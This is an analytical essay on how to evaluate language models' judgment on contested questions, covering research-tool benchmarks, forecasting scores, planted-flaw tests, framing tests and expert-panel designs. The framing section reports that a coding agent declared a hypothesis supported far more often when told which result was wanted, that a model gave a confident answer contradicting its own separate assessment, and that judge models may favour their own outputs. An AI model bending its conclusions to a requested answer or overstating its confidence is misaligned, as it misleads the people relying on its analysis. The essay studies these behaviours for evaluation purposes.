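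This is good evidence against the claim that language models generally lack judgment. But rating a paper is easier in one respect than answering a contested question, because the question has already been framed and the evidence gathered. Agreement between models and experts also doesn't show that either is right. Some of the papers, or discussions of them, may have been in the models' training data.

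The study is less useful for comparing models. The stronger reasoning models did better than the lightweight ones, as we would expect if models differ in a general ability, but the team had fewer ratings from some models than from others. Klotzbücher and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, which they expect made it look weaker than it is.

### Synthesis scores and factual scores

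If synthesis is a separate ability, models should rank differently when a benchmark scores it separately. Two benchmarks for research tools allow a partial comparison.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 research requests and 2,593 grading criteria. One request is for a report on whether social media has done society more good than harm, a contested question that also involves values. Under the sample criteria, a report gains five points for covering at least five areas of society and three for mentioning a law or other policy response, and loses four for sweeping claims without citations. These criteria reward coverage and sourcing, whatever the report concludes.

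Gemini's research tool scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that unstated requirements and synthesis account for about half of all failures. This doesn't show that the tools are worse in these categories than in others, because the figures are shares of all failed criteria, and at the same failure rate a category with more criteria will have more failures. If a rubric has 20 criteria for synthesis and five for clarity, and a tool fails 40% of each, synthesis accounts for eight of the ten failures even though the tool is equally good at both.

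Sorting the requests by how much they leave open gives a more useful result. Requests at the low end include their goals and limits, while those at the high end leave at least three important things unspecified, as when someone asks what to consider in changing to a career with good prospects.

| How much the request leaves open | Gemini | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 71.2 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
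| Some | 67.2 | 65.1 | 57.1 |
| A lot | 63.0 | 64.9 | 56.7 |

Gemini's lead over Perplexity shrinks from almost 16 points to about six, and OpenAI overtakes Gemini on the most open requests. This is consistent with rankings on well-specified work predicting performance on open-ended work less well. However, the reversal is only 1.9 points, the benchmark has few requests at each level, and the paper reports no margins of error for these scores. Open requests also don't always pose contested questions. Choosing a career, for example, requires framing but may involve little conflicting evidence.

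*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer tools in February 2026 and scored four qualities separately. Its 100 tasks came from requests by users of Perplexity, which made the benchmark. Experts wrote roughly 39 criteria per task with AI help. The table shows the scores for three of the qualities, in order of factual accuracy. "Analysis" covers breadth and depth, including synthesizing sources and identifying trade-offs.

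| System | Factual accuracy | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 |
| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 35.7 | 65.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7 | 38.7 | 58.1 |
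| Average | 54.5 | 54.6 | 74.7 |

Unlike the Kosmos results, these results show no general weakness in synthesis compared with facts. The average scores for the two are almost identical, although the criteria may not be equally strict. The systems do best on presentation.

The systems also rank in mostly the same order. The rank correlation between factual accuracy and analysis is 0.89, with only three swaps between neighbours, and the correlation between presentation and analysis is 0.79. But one of the three swaps is at the top, where someone choosing a system would look first. Perplexity with Opus 4.6 leads by five points on factual accuracy but trails by seven on analysis. Among the top four systems, the correlation between factual accuracy and analysis is 0.6.

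The top two systems may have swapped places more because of length than judgment. Perplexity's reports were over 60% longer with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6, and longer reports have more room for the breadth that the analysis criteria reward. Length can't fully explain the scores, because Gemini and o3 wrote even more and scored lower. Opus 4.6 also isn't generally worse at analysis, since it beat Opus 4.5 by more than 20 points on analysis without Perplexity's software.

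Changing the judge can also change the ranking. The first four places in Zhong and colleagues' ranking were the same under all three LLM judges, and they regarded the ranking as stable. But Gemini 3 Pro, the main judge, scored OpenAI's o3 tool five points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it nine points below. Self-preference could explain Sonnet's scores, although GPT-5.2 also put Opus 4.5 ahead, by a fraction of a point.

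The high correlations are weaker evidence about contested questions than they appear. The same judge scored all the qualities of each report, which can inflate the correlations. More importantly, Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks for which "multiple experts would converge on what counts as a high-quality answer". This filter probably removed many of the questions on which analytical judgment matters most, although experts can agree that a memo is good and still disagree with its conclusion. Perplexity's own systems also came first and second on its benchmark, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

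### The same research tools on reports and debates

ResearchRubrics and DeepTRACE both tested research tools from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The reports in ResearchRubrics are graded deliverables, while DeepTRACE used debated questions, so putting the results together gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of task:

| Tool | Rubric score for reports | One-sided answers to debated questions |
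|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 80.1% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 54.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 63.1% |

Gemini wrote the best reports by the ResearchRubrics rubric but was the most one-sided of the three systems on debated questions in DeepTRACE. The two studies agree better on citation accuracy, which is easier to check. Perplexity's citations were more accurate than Gemini's in both, by 90% to 81% in ResearchRubrics and 58% to 50% in DeepTRACE.

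This result is consistent with rank disagreement, but three tools are too few to establish it. If the two rankings were unrelated, the tool that came first on reports would still come last on debates a third of the time by chance. The companies may also have updated their tools between the two tests. Finally, avoiding one-sidedness is only a small part of judgment.

No study in this section had experts grade the same model versions on both professional deliverables and contested questions.

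## How to evaluate judgment without a reference answer

Researchers can test the judgment that goes into answering a contested question, even though nobody can write an answer key for it. They can set related tasks whose results they can check later, such as forecasts, or have experts assess the answers. Each method measures only part of judgment, and a model can do well on any of them for the wrong reason.

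### Forecasts scored after the event

A forecasting test asks for the probability of a future event, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The usual measure is

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a model puts the chance that California's fast-food restaurants will employ fewer people at the end of 2027 than a year earlier at 70%. If employment falls, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

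A forecaster can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is 70%, these are the average scores for different forecasts:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The differences are small compared with the luck in any single outcome. It would take about 340 questions like this one for the gap between the 60% and 70% forecasters to reach twice its standard error.

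The best-known test of this kind is ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from prediction markets and generates the other half from databases such as economic statistics. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a model run in October 2025 scored 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had probably caught up by July 2026. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. However, the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions.

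Results from the forecasting site Metaculus are similar. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

A forecaster can score well by copying a good source. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price, which is already a decent forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting this price unchanged would earn 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both may well have improved on the price. ForecastBench's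 own baseline runs had a median of 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it. The main leaderboard also allows search tools and combinations of models, so it ranks whole systems and is weak evidence of which underlying model has the best judgment.

Forecasts are also a limited test of judgment about causes. A model might correctly predict that employment will rise in states that raise their minimum wage, even if the increases themselves eliminate jobs, because states may raise it when their economies are booming. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about elections and the economy. It reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts ("if X happens, will Y?"). The institute's researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one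 thing and see what difference it makes.

### Results that nobody has published yet

Randomised trials avoid the problem with causes because chance decides who gets the treatment. A researcher can test models by collecting the plans of trials whose results are not yet public, asking the models to predict the effects, and comparing the predictions with the results once they are published.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models' forecasts of 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all reporting randomised trials. The models received the trial plans but had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome on the 862 effects released after its training data ended. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average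 effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time, so their stated uncertainty was fairly accurate.

The main danger is that a model has already seen the result. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures, asked the models to report any results they recalled, and checked that the models still beat the simple predictions without the papers they had predicted best. Selection bias is harder to avoid. Most of the 14,103 questions from the trial plans had no clear match in the published papers, and trials with detailed plans may be easier to predict. Because most effects are small and positive, a model can also do well by predicting such effects without weighing evidence about the particular treatment.

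Small tests of this kind are quick to score but take a lot of work to set up. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used unpublished AI research ideas that experts had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out. A system had to predict whether each idea would beat an existing method, and it was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

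### Planted flaws

Researchers can also insert known errors into a set of papers, ask a model to assess the papers, and count how many of the errors it finds.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, a wide enough range to tell systems apart. All the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Noticing what is missing is part of analytical judgment, so those seven may deserve more weight than their 7% share of the errors.

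Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would catch all 100 errors and still be useless. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by including a clean copy of each paper alongside three damaged ones, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Even then, a published paper may already contain real errors, so some apparent false alarms on the clean copy could be correct. The planted errors can be doubtful too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors and found that 33 were valid, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous.

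One way to test graders is to plant errors in a finished analysis. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) tested AI graders on an intact project and seven copies with one error each. One copy had a headline that contradicted its own main finding, and another presented an association as a causal effect. The graders gave the intact project 95% on average, and only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially. A benchmark that used these graders would barely distinguish a sound analysis from one that draws the wrong conclusion from its own results.

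Researchers could test judgment about a contested question by planting flaws in the evidence. For example, they might include one study twice under different titles, or remove the passage of a review that lists the excluded studies.

### Changing the wording or the desired conclusion

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from their willingness to let something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Framing tests measure that willingness. Researchers keep the evidence the same, reword the question or hint at the answer they want, and see whether the conclusion changes.

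In an example from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), someone asks GPT-6 Sol whether anyone has studied a research question. Its ordinary answer begins "Yes—substantially". When asked for a separate judgment on the same evidence, the model answered no and gave a 30% probability that an earlier study existed. A user who saw only the first answer might have dropped an open question.

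*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed. Two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, each carried out the whole analysis 20 times. Telling them to take the view of an anti-immigration researcher changed some of their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Explicitly telling Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis raised the share of runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, reports that the same instruction had little effect on Codex.

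Some of Claude Code's change came from following the instruction, which asked for supporting results. A careful analyst could have supplied them and still reported that most of the evidence didn't support the hypothesis. A ranking on deliverables could easily miss this difference between the agents, or even favour the more obedient one. But a test of one hypothesis on two agents can't show which company's models resist pressure better in general.

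A model that always gives the same answer passes every framing test, even if that answer is wrong. Rewording can also change what a question means, in which case the answer should change. Testers therefore need experts to confirm that two versions of a question are equivalent, and they need a second test in which the model should change its answer.

### Replacing a key study

The opposite test changes the evidence and keeps the question the same, which requires some idea of how far a conclusion should move. *EDB-Bio*, a benchmark from the company that makes Kosmos, gives a model a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a type of cancer cell. The model then receives up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true after each. Scientists have already tested the hypothesis directly, but the model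 doesn't see that result.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Every model also overreacted to new results. The worst, an untrained version of the small model Qwen3, shifted its probabilities about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. The model with the best Brier score, which the team had trained for the task, still overreacted more than a related model with a worse score. So a good forecasting score doesn't guarantee that a model adjusts its probabilities by the right amount when it sees new evidence.

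The minimum-wage question shows how to apply this to a contested question. The procedure could be:

1. Give the model a packet with the main reviews, the newer studies and a summary of what researchers know about people leaving states after an increase. The real evidence doesn't establish why they leave.
2. Ask for a short analysis and the probability that past US increases caused only small job losses, meaning an own-wage elasticity above −0.4.
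3. In a new session, replace the summary on migration with an invented study that settles the matter one way or the other, and ask again.
4. Repeat each version several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

Before seeing any answers, economists with different views say which way each replacement should move the probability and which replacement should move it most. These are invented results for three models:

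| What the packet reports about migration | Right direction | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown | Starting point | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| People left because the increase cost them their jobs | Down | 50% | 74% | 10% |
| Same finding, from a single county | Down, by less | 68% | 74% | 12% |
| People left because of housing costs | Up | 80% | 76% | 92% |

Converting probabilities to odds makes the size of a move easier to judge. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Suppose the economists think the job-loss finding would be three times as likely if losses were large as if they were small. The odds should then fall by a factor of three, to 1 to 1, which is model X's 50%. Model Z's 10% means odds of 1 to 9, a fall by a factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, model Z moved as far as three such studies would justify. It also treated one county almost like the whole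 country. Model Y's answer barely changed whatever evidence it was given, so the answer probably came from its training.

Model Y's response might be defensible, because its training data covered the real debate, and a surprising study absent from that data could be wrong or invented. Testers can tell the model to treat the packet as accurate, or set the question in a fictional country, though a fictional setting also removes background knowledge that a good analyst would use. Economists may also disagree about the factor of three, so it is safer to score only the direction of each move and which moves are larger. People who disagree about the conclusion can often agree on those.

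### Blind comparison with written reasons

None of these tests measures the quality of a whole analysis, including whether it addresses the right question. To measure that, researchers need experts to read the answers. In a blind comparison, each expert reads two or more unlabelled answers to the same question, says which is best, and writes down why.

First Proof (2026), a recent mathematics test, is a good model. It had 30 expert reviewers grade anonymised solutions to ten research problems, with separate marks for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, and published their reports. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine, but a third of its answers got negative average marks for exposition. A single overall preference would have mixed these qualities. Wrong answers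 also lost points, so a system scored better by giving no answer than a wrong one.

Experts can't settle a contested question the way they can settle whether a proof is correct, but they can still mark separately whether an analysis gets its facts right, whether its conclusion follows from the evidence and whether its confidence is appropriate. Written reasons make these marks easier to check. If an expert writes that a memo counts 36 studies twice, a colleague can confirm it from the lists of studies, but nobody can confirm that a memo "lacks depth". Even an accurate reason may not be why the expert gave the mark.

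### Opposing experts and what to do when they disagree

Experts who all hold the same view may reward answers that share it. A panel judging answers about minimum wages should therefore include economists who have found substantial job losses, economists who have found few, and perhaps some labour economists who haven't taken a side. The organisers should choose the panel before seeing any answers and record each member's position.

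They should also report the groups' marks separately. In this invented example, two memos have the same average:

| | Experts who expect large losses | Experts who expect small losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo P | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Memo Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Memo P pleased the experts who already agreed with it, while memo Q got moderate marks from both groups. A reader who doesn't know which side is right has more reason to trust the reasoning in memo Q, but the average mark doesn't show this. Likewise, if both groups rank the same model first, that result doesn't depend on who was on the panel, but if they rank different models first, there is no single ranking to report.

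Some disagreement is only noise, and averaging is the right way to reduce it. To distinguish noise from a real difference in standards, organisers can ask each expert to re-mark some answers a few weeks later. If experts agree with their own earlier verdicts 90% of the time but with the opposing group only 60% of the time, the two groups have different standards. If they also agree with themselves only 60% of the time, the study needs more marks per answer.

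Opposing panels suit only contested questions, because giving a few dissenters half the seats would make a settled question look open.

### Critique, revision and readers' decisions

Experts can also test how a model responds to criticism. The model writes an analysis, an expert from each side writes the strongest objection they can, and the model revises its analysis. Other experts then compare the two versions without knowing which came first. The organisers should include an objection that both sides know to be wrong, because a model that accepts every objection could otherwise look open-minded. A model with good judgment will accept the valid objections and explain why the wrong one fails. This method doesn't test whether the model would raise the objections unprompted, which a user working alone needs it to do.

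The most practical test is whether an analysis helps its readers make more accurate predictions. Researchers randomly assign people to read model A's analysis, model B's analysis or just the abstracts of the main studies. The readers then make forecasts or predict the results of unpublished studies on the same topic, and the researchers compare each group's Brier scores. This catches an analysis that makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

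Testing an analysis by how much it improves readers' forecasts requires many readers, because forecasting skill varies more between readers than it does with the analysis they read. Suppose that readers' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 and that the better analysis lowers the average by 0.02. Researchers would need about 250 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The test also has the same weakness as other tests based on forecasts, since an analysis that helps people predict next year's employment may not help them work out what caused it.

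### A study that could answer the question

These methods can show whether a model has good judgment in some respect. To find out whether rankings on graded deliverables predict it, researchers have to give the same models both kinds of task. One workable design is:

1. **Models.** Test at least 20 models from several companies, using the same version of each model, the same search tools and the same time limit throughout.
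2. **Deliverables.** Use a set of professional tasks like GDPval's and score them in the usual way, since the question is about the usual rankings.
3. **Contested questions.** Have experts write 40 new questions in several fields, based on evidence that appeared after the models' training ended. Experts on both sides confirm that each question is still open.
4. **Answers.** Have each model answer every question twice, in separate sessions, in 600 to 700 words of plain text. Anything outside those limits goes back to the model for rewriting.
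5. **Grading.** Have four experts, two from each side, grade every answer without knowing which model wrote it.
6. **Analysis.** Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, and estimate its uncertainty by resampling the models, questions and experts.

With 20 models, the contested questions would require 20 × 40 × 2 × 4 = 6,400 grades. At half an hour each, grading would take 3,200 hours, or one 40-hour week for 80 experts.

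Asking a model the same questions more than once matters because chance can change the ranking of models with similar scores. When Vivalt gave Claude Fable 5 the same prompts again, its mean squared error fell by 0.0027, from 0.0323 to 0.0296. Four models from two companies had scored within 0.0009 of each other on the same questions.

The researchers also need something to compare the correlation with. Suppose it is 0.6. To estimate the maximum possible value, they can split the contested questions into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If the halves correlate at 0.25, the full set has a reliability of 2 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. Even a perfect measure of the same ability would then correlate with it at only about √0.4 = 0.63, so 0.6 would be close to the maximum. If the halves correlate at 0.65, the maximum is about 0.89, and 0.6 is well below it. The researchers should also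 correlate scores on the deliverables with scores on a second set from other occupations. If that correlation is also 0.6, contested questions are no harder to predict than any other unfamiliar work. They should report the result for the leading models separately, since most users choose among those. If human experts also answered some of the questions and completed some of the deliverables, the same study could measure the level gap.

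### Why six models are too few

A cheaper study might test only the six best-known models. Here is an invented result:

| Model | Rank on deliverables | Rank on contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 6 |

The squared rank differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.6. That seems fairly high, even though the best model on deliverables ranks only fourth on contested questions.

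There are 720 possible orders of six models, and 87 of them give a correlation of 0.6 or more. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, a result this high would therefore appear 12% of the time. Counting equally strong reversals, the figure is 24%. The same result is also compatible with an almost perfect relationship, as the usual approximate 95% intervals for a correlation of 0.6 show:

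| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |

The approximation is rough for six models, and errors in grading widen all of these intervals. Even 20 models would leave a lot of uncertainty, but they could be enough to show that a relationship exists.

Vivalt's six models provide a real example of how fragile such rankings are. She calculated the errors in two ways, counting either every paper equally or every question equally:

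| Model | Rank, papers equal | Rank, questions equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.43, even though both use the same forecasts. The models in the middle are so close that a reasonable choice about averaging is enough to reorder them. If a study of six models found a correlation of 0.43 between deliverables and contested questions, that result could be due entirely to this kind of reordering.

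### Combining partial tests

A sceptic could argue that none of these methods measures judgment. Forecasting doesn't test reasoning about causes, planted flaws don't test the choice of question, and expert ratings partly reflect the experts' own views. In an experiment by Igoe and colleagues, the best forecaster was not the best at updating, which supports the objection. A model could also be tuned to do well on any one of these tests, just as models can be tuned to a rubric.

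The tests have different weaknesses, so without good judgment it is harder to do well on all of them than on any one. A stubborn model passes the framing test but fails the test that changes a key study, while a suggestible model does the reverse. Copying market prices doesn't help a model find planted flaws.

Some invented numbers show how much agreement can add. Suppose that each of four tests picks the better of two models 65% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If all four pick the same model, the chance that it really is the better one is

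0.65⁴ ÷ (0.65⁴ + 0.35⁴) = 92%

If their errors were independent, the four tests would all agree only about 19% of the time, so close pairs of models would often remain undecided. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model might do better on all four tests just because it knows more about economics. If the tests shared every error, they would be right 65% of the time when they agreed, the same as a single test. Adding another forecasting contest would therefore help less than adding a test with a different weakness, such as a panel of opposing experts.
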